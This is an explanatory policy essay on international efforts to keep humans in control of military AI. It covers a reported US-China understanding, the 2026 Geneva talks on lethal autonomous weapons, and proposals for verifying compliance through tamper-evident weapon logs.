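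The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most sweeping claim, saying on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's version is vaguer, with Xinhua quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

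Even on Bessent's account, the understanding would do little to slow an exchange. The word "major" excludes the small automatic response that could start a flash battle, and a person can be involved in launching an operation without having time to stop what follows. The understanding is still useful because neither leader can now easily defend removing human involvement altogether. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against expecting arms control from the wider AI dialogue and recommends regular contact between technical experts instead. That modest aim is suitable because the two governments have not yet signed a memorandum about telephone calls.

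### The Geneva review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

At their review conference in 2021, the parties gave themselves ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and possible measures. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking a mandate to negotiate. By September 2026, 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, backed a resolution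 calling for states to negotiate an instrument. An instrument needn't be binding, which may explain why so many more states backed the resolution.

The next review conference ended in Geneva before dawn on 21 November 2026, after a week of talks. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. A group of government experts will do the work and recommend the instrument's legal force, including whether it should be a binding protocol (Anews). Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The agreement goes further than the 2021 mandate because it commits the parties to producing an instrument by a deadline, but the consensus rule still applies to whatever the experts produce.

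Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, and about 100 countries wanted such rules. Russia led the opposition, and its procedural objections forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. The United States also resisted a binding treaty. Still, according to Antena 3's "Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici", a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, diplomats credited the American delegates with looking for a text that everyone could accept. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that Israel also opposed the binding proposal.

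China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. The position of the larger European states is less clear. Antena 3 counts European and NATO members among the supporters of a protocol, but lists Britain, France and Germany among those who preferred a non-binding agreement.

The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. An automatic ship's gun that shoots only at missiles could presumably stay in use under those rules.

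### Whether the proposed rules address speed

The proposals deal mainly with protecting civilians and complying with the laws of war. According to Human Rights Watch, the experts' September report includes a description of autonomous weapons, the need for human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the law. Human Rights Watch also says Russia and the United States weakened the text. Neither its account nor the press coverage of the conference mentions a limit on reaction time or a rule for when two sides' weapons respond to each other.

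Some of the rules could slow an exchange anyway. If a person had to approve each attack, no response could be faster than that person's decision. The ban on unpredictable weapons is less helpful than it sounds, because two swarms that are each predictable alone can still behave unpredictably together, as the two Amazon sellers' pricing programs did.

Altmann and Sauer similarly object that a voluntary code of conduct based on the laws of war would do nothing for strategic stability. They prefer a binding ban on weapons that remove life-and-death decisions from human control. Their model is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits one use of lasers in war but not the technology itself. Their ban would restrict speed indirectly, but a state that wanted only to prevent flash wars could seek a narrower ban on automatic fire at crewed ships, aircraft and territory that still allowed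 interception.

### Checking software

Any such rule would be hard to verify because, as Altmann and Sauer write, the difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may amount to a checkbox on a screen. No state would let foreigners inspect its weapons' software, and one that did could change the setting back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how nuclear inspectors distinguished the SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked alike from the outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from their warheads. AI gives off nothing comparable that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for limits, and that measures to build confidence through openness are a more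 realistic start.

Altmann and Sauer propose checking, after a weapon has been used, whether a person selected and approved the target. A treaty would require every relevant weapon to carry a "glass box" that securely records its sensor data and all communication with its operators. If a state was suspected of using a weapon autonomously, any other party could request the records. The state would send them, encrypted, to an international monitoring body for examination.

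Investigators would need to know that nobody had rewritten the records. They could check this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. A navy could deposit each day's code with the monitors and keep the file itself secret. If it later produced an altered file, the monitors would see that the file didn't match the code. Altmann and Sauer suggest that blockchains, which link records together with such codes, might help.

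The records could show how quickly an operator approved targets, as well as the approvals themselves. If an operator approved 300 targets in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, investigators could ask whether the operator had meaningfully reviewed them.

The proposal has serious gaps, though. A matching code proves that a state hasn't changed a record since depositing it, but not that the record was complete or honest. Attack drones destroy their boxes along with themselves. They could transmit the data before impact, but a weapon with no radio, like the later V2U, could not, and it is also the kind of weapon most important to check. A state under suspicion can refuse to hand anything over. The other parties must also have grounds for suspicion, which they may lack if they saw only a missile arriving.

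Above all, the encrypted logs come too late to lengthen a decision window or stop a second shot. They might discourage a government that expects to have to explain itself, and after an accident they could help a state prove that it had fired by mistake. But a government that has just lost several ships will want an answer within hours, and an inquiry into the logs would take much longer. Distance and visible behaviour are easier to verify because the other side can watch them as they happen.

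### Armed groups outside the agreements

An armed group won't sign a protocol, keep sealed records or send officers to an annual meeting. Ahead of the Geneva conference, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could find it easier to get weapons that autonomously target people unless states prohibit them (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)). A ban might reduce supplies from governments, but it would do much less to stop groups from assembling their own weapons from civilian parts and copied software.

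Agreements between states can still help when an armed group attacks one of them. If drones of a neighbour's design hit a base, a working hotline lets the attacked state ask whose they were before it responds. The neighbour may lie, but it can also offer evidence or help find the attackers. Rules that keep forces a set distance apart help less, because a militia will ignore them, and a navy that wants more room has to leave the waters near the coast.

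Limits that a state sets on its own weapons remain useful because they don't depend on the opponent's consent. Pauses may work better against armed groups than against states. A militia can rarely destroy a state's ability to retaliate, so waiting does little damage, and a pause makes sense even when the attack is very probably real. An army can intercept a militia's drones automatically and still take a day to decide whether to bomb the launch site, during which it may learn who else was there.
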